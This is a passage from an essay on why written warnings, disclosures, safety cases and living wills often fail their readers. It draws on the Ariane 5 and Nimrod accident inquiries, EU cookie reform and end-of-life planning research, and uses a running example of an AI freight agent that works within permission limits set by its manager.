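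Part of the gap between the browsers also comes from how they counted. Firefox remembered a user's exception for a site, while Chrome showed the warning again on every visit. Akhawe and Felt imagine a user who leaves one site because of a warning and visits another nine times despite the warning. Firefox would record her as ignoring 50% of warnings and Chrome 90%, for the same behavior. Chrome also barred users from bypassing warnings on some important sites, so its figures leave out cases where people might have been more careful.

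None of these studies varied only what people lose by refusing, but that loss probably matters a great deal. Someone who turns back from an infected site can usually find the same thing elsewhere, but someone who rejects a social network's terms can't join her friends there, and an Android user in 2011 who objected to one permission had to give up the whole app. The freight agent could reduce the loss by asking about an unlisted carrier only after it had found a listed one, and by showing the listed carrier's price and delay, so that the manager could refuse without leaving a container on the quay.

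### The case against mandated disclosure

In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011), the American law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue much more broadly that mandated disclosure laws rarely work and that lawmakers should largely stop relying on them. These laws require a business or professional to give people information before they make a decision, as with mortgages, medical consent and privacy policies.

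They argue that disclosure requires too much of everyone involved. Lawmakers have to pick the right facts, the business has to present them well, and the recipient has to read them, understand them and use them to decide better. A failure at any step defeats the purpose. Full disclosures are too long to read, and short ones leave out important facts. Even if each were a sensible length, there are too many for anyone to study them all and still have time for anything else. Many people also don't want to work through such decisions and would prefer advice. Lawmakers like disclosure anyway because it requires little of them and looks like action, so it can take the place of rules that would protect people better.

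Some people think consumers can be informed, and that unread contracts are a reason to write better ones. *Blind Consent?* (2023), a psychological investigation of why people don't read click-through agreements, quotes Elizabeth Warren on America's consumer finance bureau, which she designed. She based it on the "pretty simple idea" that people ought to be able to read their credit card and mortgage contracts.

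Felt and colleagues' findings support a different reply, that a disclosure need not reach everyone. About 20% of their laboratory participants knew about permissions and understood them reasonably well. The researchers suggest that this minority could protect the others by complaining in user reviews. That is plausible, because 71% of survey respondents had read some kind of review before their last installation, and six of the 25 laboratory participants had learned about permissions from reviews.

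The browser warnings are a further difficulty for Ben-Shahar and Schneider because these warnings also disclose a risk, and most people heeded every kind except Chrome's SSL warning. The two could answer that a malware warning is closer to advice than to disclosure, since it recommends one action at the moment of decision and the user doesn't have to weigh anything. A mortgage form can't easily do the same because the right choice depends on the borrower.

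Their critique therefore seems strong against long documents that people receive in bulk, and much weaker against short, rare and reliable warnings. The reply about an informed minority helps the freight manager little, because thousands of people install the same app and can warn each other, while she may be the only person who ever reads her assumption record.

### Europe's attempt to reduce cookie banners

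The European Union is trying to repair a consent system that has had most of these problems. Websites store small files called cookies on people's devices, often to track their users for advertising, and need consent for cookies that aren't necessary. The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), took effect in 2018. *(Un)informed Consent* (2019) reports that more than 60% of popular European websites displayed cookie notices after that, and that users quickly tired of them.

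Websites usually want visitors to accept their cookie banners, whereas browser makers want people to heed malware warnings. In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues examined banners on 680 British websites and found that only 11.8% met minimal requirements based on European law. In *Multiple Purposes, Multiple Problems*, Machuletz and Böhme (2019) found that people who saw a default button accepted cookies for more purposes, remembered their choice less accurately and regretted it more often.

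On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to cookie rules as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The main changes, according to Mondaq's *EU Proposes Sweeping Reforms To The GDPR, Cookie Rules, Data Act*, are that more kinds of cookies would need no consent and websites would have to accept choices that a browser sends automatically. Where a site still asked, users could answer with one click, and the site would have to respect the answer for at least six months, according to Maruccia's *Europe wants to kill the cookie pop-ups they created*.

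The browser signal was the most ambitious part. It would work as a standing rule, which is a permission decision made in advance for a whole class of actions. Kollnig (2026), in *Digital Omnibus Proposal Could Finally End Europe’s Cookie Banner Problem*, describes it as a setting that people choose once. The German article *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten* describes a more limited version, in which users would manage their choices site by site and could not refuse all tracking at once, and news media would be exempt. If that is right, people would still have had to make many decisions, though in one place and without each site designing the question.

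Several governments opposed the signal, reportedly including Germany, France and Poland. Kollnig says they feared news media would lose advertising income, and that Google had warned them this income would collapse. He points to California, where browsers have been able to send a similar signal since 2020 and online advertising has survived. Kollnig has worked on this technology himself, and the comparison is encouraging but inexact because the Californian signal covers only the sale and sharing of data.

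Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 21 October 2026 the EU member states, in the Council, agreed a negotiating position that drops the browser mechanism entirely. The Council would keep cookie rules in the existing e-privacy directive but require no consent for cookies that provide a service, measure audiences or keep a device secure. According to *Datenschutz oder Profit*, in the Austrian magazine Kosmo, the Council's text also requires a simple way to refuse, such as a single click, and bars a site from asking again for the same purpose for four months, instead of the six the Commission had proposed.

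The Council's version could still improve the banners that remain. If sites stop asking about harmless cookies, a banner will more often mean that somebody wants to track the visitor, and refusing will take less effort. People would lose their say over the exempted uses, but few of them were giving those choices much thought.

None of this is law yet. Negotiations will begin once the European Parliament agrees on its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. Its members had proposed 1,840 amendments by the summer, and Lider's *Kraj cookie bannera?* (2026) reports that the lead negotiators want committees to vote before February 2027, though there is no official date.

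## Safety documents: the Ariane 5 rocket and the Nimrod aircraft

In two well-documented accidents, engineers had considered the dangerous premise or hazard beforehand and produced paperwork about it, but the paperwork didn't help. Space agencies and air forces ought to have much better records because, unlike internet users faced with a privacy policy, their engineers are paid to write down why they think a machine is safe and to check each other's reasoning.

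### A limit to horizontal speed

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5, a new European rocket, veered off course about 40 seconds into its flight sequence, broke up and exploded. The European Space Agency and its French counterpart, CNES, set up an inquiry board under the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions. The board's report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), traces the loss to a number too big for the format in which the software stored it.

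The rocket had two identical guidance units, called inertial reference systems. Each measured the rocket's angle and motion and sent the results to the main computer, which steered by swivelling the engine nozzles. One unit was active and the other ran alongside as a backup. Their software was practically the same as on the previous rocket, Ariane 4, where it had worked well.

Part of that software aligned each unit before launch by working out which way was down and which way was north. It relied on the assumption that the rocket was standing still on the pad, so its results meant nothing after lift-off. The Ariane 4 engineers let it run for 50 seconds after the unit entered flight mode, in case somebody halted the countdown in its last few seconds. Restarting the alignment would have taken 45 minutes or more, and the rocket might have missed a short launch window. This precaution proved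 useful once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need it, but the project kept it so that both rockets would have the same software.

The alignment software calculated a value called the "horizontal bias", which depended on the rocket's horizontal speed. The program converted this value from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which can't exceed 32,767. A larger value causes an error. Programmers can protect a conversion by adding code to handle such values, but that code takes computing time, and the project had set a maximum workload of 80% for the unit's computer.

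The engineers therefore analysed every operation that could cause an error and found seven variables at risk. They protected four and left the other three, including the horizontal bias, unprotected because they reasoned that each was either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. On Ariane 4 the horizontal bias stayed within its limit because the rocket gained little horizontal speed in its first 40 seconds. Ariane 5 flew a different trajectory and gained horizontal speed five times as fast.

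| Seconds after the main engine's ignition command | Event |
|---|---|
| −3 | The guidance units enter flight mode and the alignment software keeps running |
| About 7 | The rocket lifts off |
| 36.7 | The horizontal bias exceeds the limit in the backup unit, which shuts down |
| About 0.05 later | The active unit shuts down for the same reason and sends diagnostic data, which the main computer uses as if it were flight data |
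| 39 | With the nozzles swivelled to their limit, the rocket meets the air at an angle of more than 20 degrees, breaks up and destroys itself |
| About 47 | The alignment software would have switched off |

The backup could not take over because it ran the same software on the same flight. The specification also required a unit to shut down its processor after any such error. Ariane's engineers mainly planned for random hardware faults, where switching to a healthy spare makes sense. Lions points out that the units could have kept sending their best estimates instead. The false premise about horizontal speed was therefore necessary but not sufficient for the accident.

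### Why nobody found the premise

Project partners at several contractual levels had jointly decided to leave the variables unprotected, but Lions and his colleagues found no justification for this in the source code. Lions writes that, given the amount of documentation any industrial project produces, the assumption was "essentially obscured, though not deliberately, from any external review". He also praises the project's documents as complete and traceable. Both remarks can be true, because complete documents let someone who already suspects the horizontal bias trace the decision, but don't show an outside reviewer who has never heard of the variable where to start.

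The volume of paper probably explains only part of the failure. Lions doesn't describe anyone looking for the assumption and failing to find it. A reviewer who found it would also have needed to compare it with the new trajectory, which the partners had agreed to leave out of the guidance units' specification. Lions found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to analyse the unprotected variables. The engineers seem to have judged that there was "a large margin" without calculating it for the new rocket.

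A more useful entry would have read: "The horizontal bias stays below 32,767 for as long as the alignment software runs." Anyone with a planned trajectory can test that premise by simulating the flight and checking whether the horizontal bias stays below the limit. After the accident, investigators simulated the flight with the actual trajectory and reproduced the failure.

The project had also passed up two chances to find the problem by testing. The supplier could have fed the unit simulated signals for an Ariane 5 flight, which according to Lions would have exposed the fault, but the specification didn't require this test. The project ran many simulations of the complete flight, but with software models in place of the real guidance units. It had planned to include the real units but dropped them in 1992, partly because it considered them fully qualified already. Lions accepts the technical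 reasons for this decision but sees a definite risk in assuming that earlier use on Ariane 4 had validated the units.

His board recommended that the project identify every implicit assumption in the code and its justification documents about the values the equipment would supply, and check each against the equipment's limits. It also recommended that the justification documents get as much attention as the code, and that reviewers from outside the project consider the substance of the arguments, not just check that someone had done the verifications.

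The freight manager's firm could make the same mistake. Suppose it copies the agent's settings to a second agent, which ships vaccines. The new agent inherits the $5,000 limit, but the settings don't include the reason for it, which is that the first manager was shipping insured machine parts that could sit on a quay for a week. Her assumption record may include this, but the second manager has no reason to look there. The firm could add the explanation next to the limit in one line.

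### "Safe anyway"

The Nimrod was a British maritime reconnaissance aircraft derived from the Comet, an early jet airliner. Nimrod XV230 was the first to enter service with the Royal Air Force, in 1969. On 2 September 2006 it caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had ignited on a very hot air duct in a part of the fuselage that the crew couldn't reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the loss for the government and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). In its summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, he blames design flaws that manufacturers introduced in about 1969, 1979 and 1989. The last came with the permanent equipment for mid-air refuelling, and he thinks the fuel most likely overflowed during refuelling.

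A safety case should have caught this. British military regulations introduced in September 2002 required one for every military aircraft. The defence standard defined it as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The computer scientist Rushby explains that guidelines and standards essentially specify only what evidence to produce, whereas an assurance case (the broader category that includes safety cases) must also include an argument from the evidence to the claim. In principle, this makes the premises explicit. An engineer who wants to claim that fuel won't burn in a particular compartment has to say what keeps the fuel away from the heat, and someone else can then check whether it does.

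BAE Systems, the Nimrod's manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of the aircraft's safety case, and a project team at the Ministry of Defence carried out the third. The defence technology company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. The work lasted from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to the review as quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books.

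Most of those involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. Thirty years of flying is real evidence, but the aircraft had changed somewhat since much of it was gathered. When work on the safety case began, the permanent refuelling equipment was only about 12 years old. The RAF had been using the fleet more heavily since the late 1990s, and the airframes were getting older. The fleet also had a history of fuel leaks from the 1970s and 1980s. In November 2004, before the safety case was finished, a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod, which Haddon-Cave thinks should have been a "wake up call".

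BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Some hazards were in both groups, including H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the hot-air duct. The engineers had listed the fatal hazard well before the accident but had not properly assessed it.

According to Haddon-Cave, the people involved then relied on each other. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems implied that it had finished the task and deliberately withheld how many hazards remained open. The ministry's team, which Haddon-Cave says "outsourced its thinking", had put a relatively junior person in charge of the project and did not read the company's reports carefully. QinetiQ sent someone inadequately briefed to the critical meeting and later signed off the work without reading any of the reports. The ministry's team then dealt with the remaining hazards itself and classed H73 as "Tolerable".

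This is rubber-stamping by people whose job was to examine the document. Each signature also gave the next person less reason to open the file. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) adds that the sign-off happened during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. Very few people at RAF Kinloss, where the fleet was based, knew the safety case existed, so the crews and mechanics who knew the aircraft best never had a chance to object.

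BAE Systems responded that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined", as quoted in *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*, from the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. However, according to Army Technology, George Baber, the air commodore who had led the ministry's team, told the inquest that mistakes were made in the hazard assessment, which could otherwise have identified the fault.

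Haddon-Cave is certain that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss of XV230. That seems likely, since hazard H73 was already on the list and only needed to be assessed properly. But it is easier to identify the right hazard after a fire, and somebody would still have had to pay for the repair or ground the aircraft while the ministry was trying to cut the costs of its logistics organisation by 20%. Haddon-Cave also says that XV230 would probably have retired before 2006 if its replacement had not been late.

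### What a shorter document would fix

Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases, but with one concise document for each type of aircraft, updated throughout the aircraft's life and backed by a single register of risks. The air force or its regulator should write it instead of a contractor, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He wanted to call it a "Risk Case", to remind everyone that its purpose was to manage risk and not to assume safety. It should also be accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite".

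In the speech, Haddon-Cave lists the faults he had found in military safety cases generally. Consultants wrote long reports partly to justify their invoices and to give the reports a "thud factor". They gave trivial hazards as much space as catastrophic ones. They described old aircraft as designed, ignoring decades of wear. Auditors checked whether people had followed the process, without asking whether the argument was any good. An expert witness had made much the same complaint about railway audits to Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash, and Lions had asked for reviews of substance in 1996. By 2009, three inquiries in three industries had identified this problem.

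In a statement that December, headed *Nimrod Review* (2009), Haddon-Cave welcomed the ministry's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases. Ministry of Defence guidance still uses the old name, "safety case", though it has a section on reviewing and approving assumptions. Unread documents remained a concern in the nuclear industry too. RoSPA, a British accident-prevention charity, reports that a member of the nuclear regulator's staff proposed testing safety cases on criteria that included whether they were concise and whether people could use them day to day.

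A shorter document, just a page of operating limits, might well have saved the Ariane if someone had compared it with the flight plan. Lions thinks every mission-critical device should come with a statement of its limits, and that such a statement would have shown that the guidance unit couldn't cope with the new trajectory.

It is less clear that shorter documents would have saved the Nimrod. People might have been more willing to read ten pages than a shelf of reports, and it would have been harder to miss that 40% of the hazards were marked "Open". But if everyone already believed the aircraft was safe, they could have written that in ten pages too. The Ariane engineers had questioned their premise, and their answer happened to be right for the old rocket, but the people who later needed to reconsider it didn't know it was there. Better indexing would not have helped with the Nimrod, because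 everybody knew the aircraft was believed to be safe and hardly anyone treated that belief as a premise that could be false.

The Nimrod project needed someone with a reason to argue that the aircraft was unsafe. Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York whose warnings Haddon-Cave repeats, says that a safety case requires one person to develop it and another to challenge its assumptions, and that the challenger is too often missing. He and his colleague John McDermid also advise engineers to argue that the risks are controlled instead of arguing that the system is safe. Engineers who make this more modest claim have to name the risks and the controls, so readers can see when a fire hazard hasn't been assessed. But appointing a challenger isn't enough, because the Nimrod project had an independent adviser that signed the documents without reading them.

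Haddon-Cave would also let the people who use the equipment write much of the safety case. They know about leaks and worn parts that a consultant may never see. But they might also share the belief that an aircraft is safe because they have always returned home in it, so they can't entirely replace an outside reviewer. The freight manager would have the same difficulty after six months of trouble-free bookings, because those bookings don't show what happens when an uninsured container goes overboard.

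### Do safety cases prevent accidents?

Safety cases have many defenders. Even Haddon-Cave, their best-known critic, calls them "invaluable" when people use them properly, because they give engineers a structure for anticipating and reducing risks. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) cites the Nimrod as support for them. If a careful safety case would have saved the aircraft, as Haddon-Cave found, then safety cases are crucial, but only if people use them effectively.

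This argument is a little too convenient, because no accident could count against the method. An accident that follows a bad safety case becomes a reason for better safety cases, and one that a good safety case prevents goes unnoticed. The defence is more persuasive if its supporters can say in advance what makes a safety case good, and if organisations can regularly produce good ones under ordinary budgets and deadlines. The Nimrod project had four years and several hundred thousand pounds. If that was not enough to produce a good one, the fault may lie with the method's demands as well as with the people.

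Critics also doubt that safety cases deserve their standing. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has questioned the method in several papers. Sujan et al. (2016) describe safety cases as an accepted way to show disciplined risk management in high-hazard industries such as petrochemicals, but also cite studies that found a lack of evidence about how well they work as a regulatory tool.

Researchers have been slow to fill that gap. A report commissioned by NASA (Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill, 2015) collected twelve examples of assurance cases from different fields and reviewed the methods for evaluating them. Five years later, *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* still treated as open questions what the process looks like when it is going well and which research methods could show whether it works. The same year, a NASA researcher gave a talk called *Towards Efficacy Hypotheses for Safety Cases*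 (Graydon, 2020), a title that suggests the field was still working out what to test.

Part of the difficulty is that major accidents are rare. Suppose an industry has one a year and safety cases halve the rate. By a rough calculation, researchers would need about 45 years of records from before the change and another 45 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Over 90 years, nearly everything else about the industry would change too. Air forces lose too few aircraft to compare safety documents the way a hospital can compare two versions of a checklist, using a few months of data on complications.

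The lack of evidence therefore doesn't show that safety cases fail. There is also little compelling evidence that the main alternative, following a detailed technical standard, works. Researchers could run smaller, quicker experiments, such as planting false premises in a realistic safety case and counting how many the reviewers find. This would show whether the documents help anyone notice a violated premise, though not how many accidents the method prevents.

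*Safety Case Development*, a paper on industrial practice, describes safety cases as growing larger, more complex and more expensive to produce. If nobody can measure how much an extra hundred pages contribute to safety, it is hard to show that they contribute nothing, so they stay in.

### How safety work accumulates

Drew Rae, one of the researchers who ran the trial of "Take 5" cards, coined the term "safety clutter" for this kind of growth in 2018 with David Provan and other colleagues, according to Lingard's *What is safety clutter, really?* It means the procedures, documents, roles and activities that accumulate in the name of safety but don't make the actual work safer. Clutter takes time from more useful precautions and gets in the way of the job. It also makes people cynical, so they comply superficially and may stop taking the useful procedures seriously too.

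Rae and colleagues identify three ways clutter arises. An organisation may duplicate an activity, for example by asking for the same information on two forms. It may generalise, applying a precaution designed for one dangerous job to all jobs. Or it may over-specify, prescribing a procedure in more detail than the work needs. Discussing the paper on the podcast The Safety of Work, Rae says that when two activities perform the same function, at least one must be unnecessary.

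Safety engineers often duplicate checks on purpose. A surgical team confirms the patient's identity twice because people make mistakes. A second check is useful if it could succeed where the first one fails. Ariane 5's two guidance units gave good protection against a random hardware fault but none against a design error that they shared. QinetiQ's signature on the Nimrod's safety case added nothing for a similar reason, because its staff relied on the same handover meetings as the ministry's team and hadn't looked at anything else.

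Clutter is hard to remove mainly because it is so much easier to add. None of the organisations studied demanded evidence before adding a safety activity, according to *How organisations accumulate safety clutter and how to reduce it*, a summary of the research by the software vendor myosh. Someone who wants to remove an activity usually has to show that nothing will go wrong without it, which is nearly impossible when accidents are rare. They also risk blame, because investigators can point to the missing form after an accident, while nobody is blamed for the hours colleagues spent filling it in. Lingard finds construction firms reluctant to remove procedures even though they worry that their safety systems are bloated.

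Attempts to simplify can also backfire because, according to the vendor's summary, they are likely to make documents too general. A company that merges five specific forms into one has fewer documents, but the general form doesn't fit any job particularly well. The freight manager's record would have the same problem if she replaced its three precise rows with "normal trading conditions apply".

Ariane 5's alignment software served no purpose after lift-off. Lions presumes the project kept it because people thought it unwise to change working software unless somebody proved the change necessary. His board recommended the opposite default, that no software function should run during flight unless it is needed.

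An organisation could apply that rule to its assumption records and delete any entry that nobody can justify keeping. But the Ariane engineers were also trying to avoid unnecessary work when they left the horizontal bias unprotected, and they needed to check their reason again when the rocket changed. Anyone who deletes a row from the freight record should therefore note why the deletion seemed safe, although this adds to the record-keeping.

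## Living wills: instructions written for a situation not yet seen

Someone who writes a living will states which treatments she would want if she became too ill to decide. The Ariane engineers could have tested their premise against a planned trajectory, but she has to guess at the illness, the treatments and her own future feelings, perhaps many years ahead. Researchers have studied what happens to these documents in hospitals, so there is fairly direct evidence on whether such instructions help the people who later have to apply them.

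### A document or a person

A living will takes effect only when the patient can no longer make her own decisions, and other people have to apply it. They must decide whether she is incapable, whether the situation she described has arisen, and what her instructions require. If she has refused a ventilator "when there is no hope of recovery", they have to judge when that point has come.

She can instead name a proxy, usually by signing a durable power of attorney for health care. When a decision is needed, the proxy talks to the doctors and tries to choose as she would have. She doesn't have to predict her illness, but she must trust the proxy's judgment. The term "advance directive" covers both documents, and many forms combine them. "Advance care planning" is the wider process of thinking about future treatment, discussing it with family and doctors, and perhaps writing something down.

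### Five conditions

Fagerlin and Schneider (2004) argued in *Enough* that the living will had failed as a public policy and that no redesign would rescue it. They reasoned that living wills work only if every step in a series succeeds. People must complete one, know what they will want, and state it clearly. The document must then reach whoever is deciding, and that person must understand and follow it. Schneider later co-wrote a case against mandated disclosure that has the same structure.

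Most people never complete a living will. Fagerlin and Schneider put the American completion rate at roughly 18%. In one study of dialysis patients, all thought living wills were a good idea, but only 35% had one. Procrastination explains some of this, but many people would rather not decide in advance. In two large studies, 71% and 78% of patients preferred to leave the final decision about resuscitation to their family and doctor. Naming a person to decide seems to be easier. Of the 186 Australian inpatients surveyed in *Are older and seriously ill inpatients planning ahead for future medical care?*, 52% had appointed someone to decide for them and 27% had recorded their wishes.

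People who do complete a living will may not know what they will want. When researchers described the same treatment to 201 elderly people in different ways, 12% chose it after a negative description, 18% after the wording of a directive already in use, and 30% after a positive description. Preferences also change with time and illness. In an analysis of eleven studies, about 71% of preferences for life-sustaining treatment stayed the same over periods of up to about two years. In one study, patients wanted less treatment just after a hospital stay, and had almost returned to their original views three to six months later. People often don't notice that they have changed their minds, so they see no reason to revise the document.

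Stating a preference clearly is also difficult. Schneider asked people who had signed living wills what was in them, and the most common answer was, in full, "It says I don't want to be a vegetable." The first forms were too general to settle anything. Their designers then produced detailed questionnaires, which asked people more than they could understand, and later "values histories", which asked about a patient's broad beliefs so that others could infer which treatments the patient would want. Fagerlin and Schneider think better drafting can't fix this. The writer has to decide exactly what rule she wants, imagine every circumstance in which it might apply, and find words that cover only those circumstances. Legislators can't do this either, which is why courts have to interpret statutes. Commercial contracts have gaps for the same reason. Property wills work better because most people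 have few plausible heirs, and because lawyers usually write and interpret them using phrases with settled meanings.

The document then often goes missing. Researchers checked the hospital charts of 182 patients who had completed a living will before admission, and only 16% of the charts contained it. In another study, 35% of nursing home residents arrived at the hospital with theirs. If that figure and the 71% were independent, only about a quarter of those residents' instructions on any given treatment would have reached the hospital and still matched what the patient wanted. Fagerlin and Schneider concede that this is the easiest of the five conditions to fix, though they thought the cost would be unjustifiable. Electronic records have probably lowered that cost since 2004.

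### What a reader gains from the document

The last condition is that the document changes decisions. *Advance directives as acts of communication* (Ditto et al., 2001) reports a randomised trial that tested part of this. Some elderly patients completed a living will about particular illnesses and treatments, others completed one about their values, and a control group completed none. Each patient's surrogate, usually a spouse or child, then predicted which treatments the patient would choose. Surrogates were right about 70% of the time without a living will and no more accurate with one, even when they had discussed it with the patient just before predicting.

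The task was hypothetical, so it can't show how relatives behave at a real bedside. But it ruled out several of the usual reasons a living will might fail, since the document was recent, at hand and about the questions the surrogates had to answer. Perhaps a form adds little to decades of acquaintance. A related study that Fagerlin and Schneider describe partly supports this explanation. Emergency doctors who had never met the patients predicted their wishes more accurately after reading their directives. But the patients' regular doctors did not improve, even though few of them can have known a patient as well as a spouse does.

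Relatives and patients feel more confident when there is a living will. *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard* found that partners who had discussed the end of life were more confident in their decisions, but no more likely to decide as they thought the other would want. Confidence has some value to a grieving family, but Fagerlin and Schneider object that it would be odd to defend a tool for patients' autonomy on the ground that it "deceives them into confidence".

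Hospital studies help explain why directives had so little effect on treatment. Joan Teno and colleagues found no sign that doctors deliberately ignored them. The instructions were vague, relatives were absent or overwhelmed, and nobody thought the moment had come to apply them. Doctors withdrew treatment only after they had tried it and the patient seemed "absolutely, hopelessly ill". By then, more treatment looked futile whatever the patient had written. Doctors had some reason to wait that long, because patients with heart failure typically still have an even chance of living another six months on the day before they die.

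Doctors' own views also affect how they interpret instructions. One group of doctors considered a directive refusing specific treatments, from a patient who had also named a proxy and talked to the doctor. All were willing to withhold resuscitation, 80% to withhold antibiotics, and only 13% to withhold pain medication. Few readers would want more doctors to withhold pain medication, and the patient may not have meant to refuse it. The doctors' reluctance probably protected patients from a form more sweeping than their wishes.

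Fagerlin and Schneider conclude that the United States should repeal the Patient Self-Determination Act, which requires hospitals to inform patients about advance directives. One estimate put hospitals' start-up cost at about $102 million. Fagerlin and Schneider would keep living wills for patients whose crisis is close and whose preferences are strong and specific, and tell everyone else about proxies.

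Their evidence for that recommendation is weaker. Surrogates' predictions were right about 70% of the time, and about 71% of patients' own preferences stayed the same. The two studies measured different things, but they give little reason to think that a spouse's guess is more accurate than a fairly recent document. Appointing a proxy also doesn't ensure that the proxy decides. In 30 of 39 cases where a patient had lost capacity and the directive was in the chart, someone other than the appointed proxy made the decisions. The better argument for proxies is that they can ask questions about the illness the patient actually has.

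### Evidence that planning can work

Two studies published in 2010 were more favourable. *Advance directives and outcomes of surrogate decision making before death* (Silveira, Kim and Langa, 2010) used interviews with people who knew 3,746 Americans who had died between 2000 and 2006 aged 60 or over. Of these Americans, 42.5% had needed a decision about treatment, and 70.3% of that group had lost the capacity to make it. About 30% of the sample therefore ended up in the situation for which people write directives, and 67.6% of them had one. That is far above the 18% for living wills, partly because the figure includes powers of attorney and partly because older and sicker people have more reason to prepare.

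*Translation of patients' advance directives in intensive care units*, a review, summarises a study in which 83% of people who had asked for limited care and 97% of those who had asked only for comfort received what they asked for. People with directives were also less likely to receive every possible treatment. But the same informant usually described both the patient's wishes and the care after the patient had died, and may have remembered them as more alike than they were. People who write living wills also mostly want less treatment and may have told their families so, so the study can't separate the effect of the document from that of the preference.

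Several earlier studies in intensive care found that patients with and without directives received much the same treatment. These studies may understate the effect of directives because they left out patients whose families successfully refused intensive care. The same review lists a study of 401 intensive care patients in which 11% of those whose directives refused resuscitation received it anyway. Only 5% of the patients had directives, so that 11% is about two people.

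The strongest favourable evidence is a randomised trial by Detering, Hancock and colleagues, *The impact of advance care planning on end of life care* (2010). They recruited 309 competent inpatients aged 80 or over at a Melbourne hospital. Half received usual care. The others were offered planning with a trained nurse or similar professional, who discussed their goals, encouraged them to appoint a surrogate and filed their wishes prominently in the hospital record. Families attended 72% of the discussions, and the doctors knew about the programme. Within six months, 56 patients had died.

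| Patients who died | Planning (29) | Usual care (27) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors knew the patient's wishes and followed them | 25 | 8 |
| Doctors knew the wishes but did not follow them | 1 | 2 |
| Nobody had established the wishes | 3 | 17 |

Doctors knew and followed the wishes of 86% of the patients in the planning group and 30% of the others. Nearly all of the difference comes from the bottom row. Doctors in both groups usually followed the wishes they knew about, so the programme seems to have worked mainly because someone asked patients what they wanted. Relatives of patients in the planning group also had fewer symptoms of stress, anxiety and depression afterwards.

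The study covered one hospital and a small number of deaths. Two researchers who helped run the planning programme also judged whether doctors had followed patients' wishes, and they could probably often tell from the record which group a patient had been in. Still, the difference between the groups is too large to attribute easily to generous scoring.

The signed form was not essential. Of the 29 patients in the planning group who died, only 14 had completed a formal plan, and eight had their spoken wishes noted on a card. Detering and colleagues say that documentation alone is unlikely to improve care.

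The conversations also changed what people asked for. At enrolment, 74% of the planning group said they would want life-prolonging treatment. Among the 108 who recorded wishes after a discussion, only three wanted it unconditionally, while 39 wanted it if the doctor expected a good outcome and 39 refused it. The first interview seems to have allowed only yes, no or don't know, which explains part of the change. The rest suggests that people's first answers were poorly considered or that the facilitators influenced them. Either way, a five-minute form would have recorded quite different wishes.

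Good planning also takes time. The Melbourne discussions lasted a median of 60 minutes. When researchers taped experienced American doctors discussing directives with their patients, the median discussion lasted 5.6 minutes, and the patient spoke for 1.7 of them.

A smaller Swiss trial, *Advance care planning for the severely ill in the hospital*, reproduced only part of the Melbourne result. It enrolled 115 patients and gave the control group an extra consultation with social services. After six months, surrogates or doctors knew the patient's wishes in 62% of cases with planning and 30% without. But patients in the planning group were no more likely to have their wishes fulfilled, except that more of them died where they wanted to (29% against 11%).

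### The dispute since 2021

Three prominent American palliative care doctors revived the argument when they turned against the wider practice of advance care planning. In *What's Wrong With Advance Care Planning?*, Morrison, Meier and Arnold (2021) extend the earlier chain to eight steps, all of which must succeed. Among the added steps, clinicians must be able to draw out a patient's values, surrogates must put the patient's wishes before their own, and the health system must pay for the care the patient wanted.

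They cite a review of 80 systematic reviews, which found no evidence that planning made care more likely to match patients' goals. They also cite five large trials, with more than 15,000 participants in total, that found no meaningful difference in patients' use of health care, their quality of life or whether care matched their goals. This is far more evidence than a study of 56 deaths in Melbourne, but some of it is only loosely relevant. The largest trial, with 12,479 nursing home residents, tested a video. Another tested default options within directives. *Advance care planning in patients with advanced cancer* (Korfage et al., 2020), a six-country trial, used emotional functioning and symptoms as its main outcomes. A patient could have felt no better after 12 weeks and still received the care she wanted when she died.

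Defenders reply that planning is necessary for good care even if it isn't sufficient. Morrison and colleagues answer that promoting it takes staff time that hospitals could use for other care, and that a document can take the place of a conversation. They write that during the COVID-19 pandemic, overwhelmed hospitals made treatment decisions from written directives without talking to the patient or surrogate. The freight manager's line "insurance: confirmed" created the same danger, because it stopped others from checking.

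The two sides agree on more than their headlines suggest. In *Response to Morrison, Advance Directives/Care Planning*, Montgomery, Hickman and colleagues replied to an editorial in which Morrison had called planning "clear, simple, and wrong". They shared his disappointment with the research but thought the practice "unclear, complex", and possibly right. In their reply to the 2021 article, Rebecca Sudore and a group of researchers who run planning trials noted wide agreement that planning should prepare patients and those close to them for medical decisions, according to UCSF's summary, *Dr. Sudore and ACP Trialist Group published a Response in JAMA Viewpoint*. When the medical podcast GeriPal brought the opponents together in March 2022, its hosts were surprised by how much the two sides agreed. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether to keep encouraging healthy people to plan.

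### A proxy now, detailed orders later

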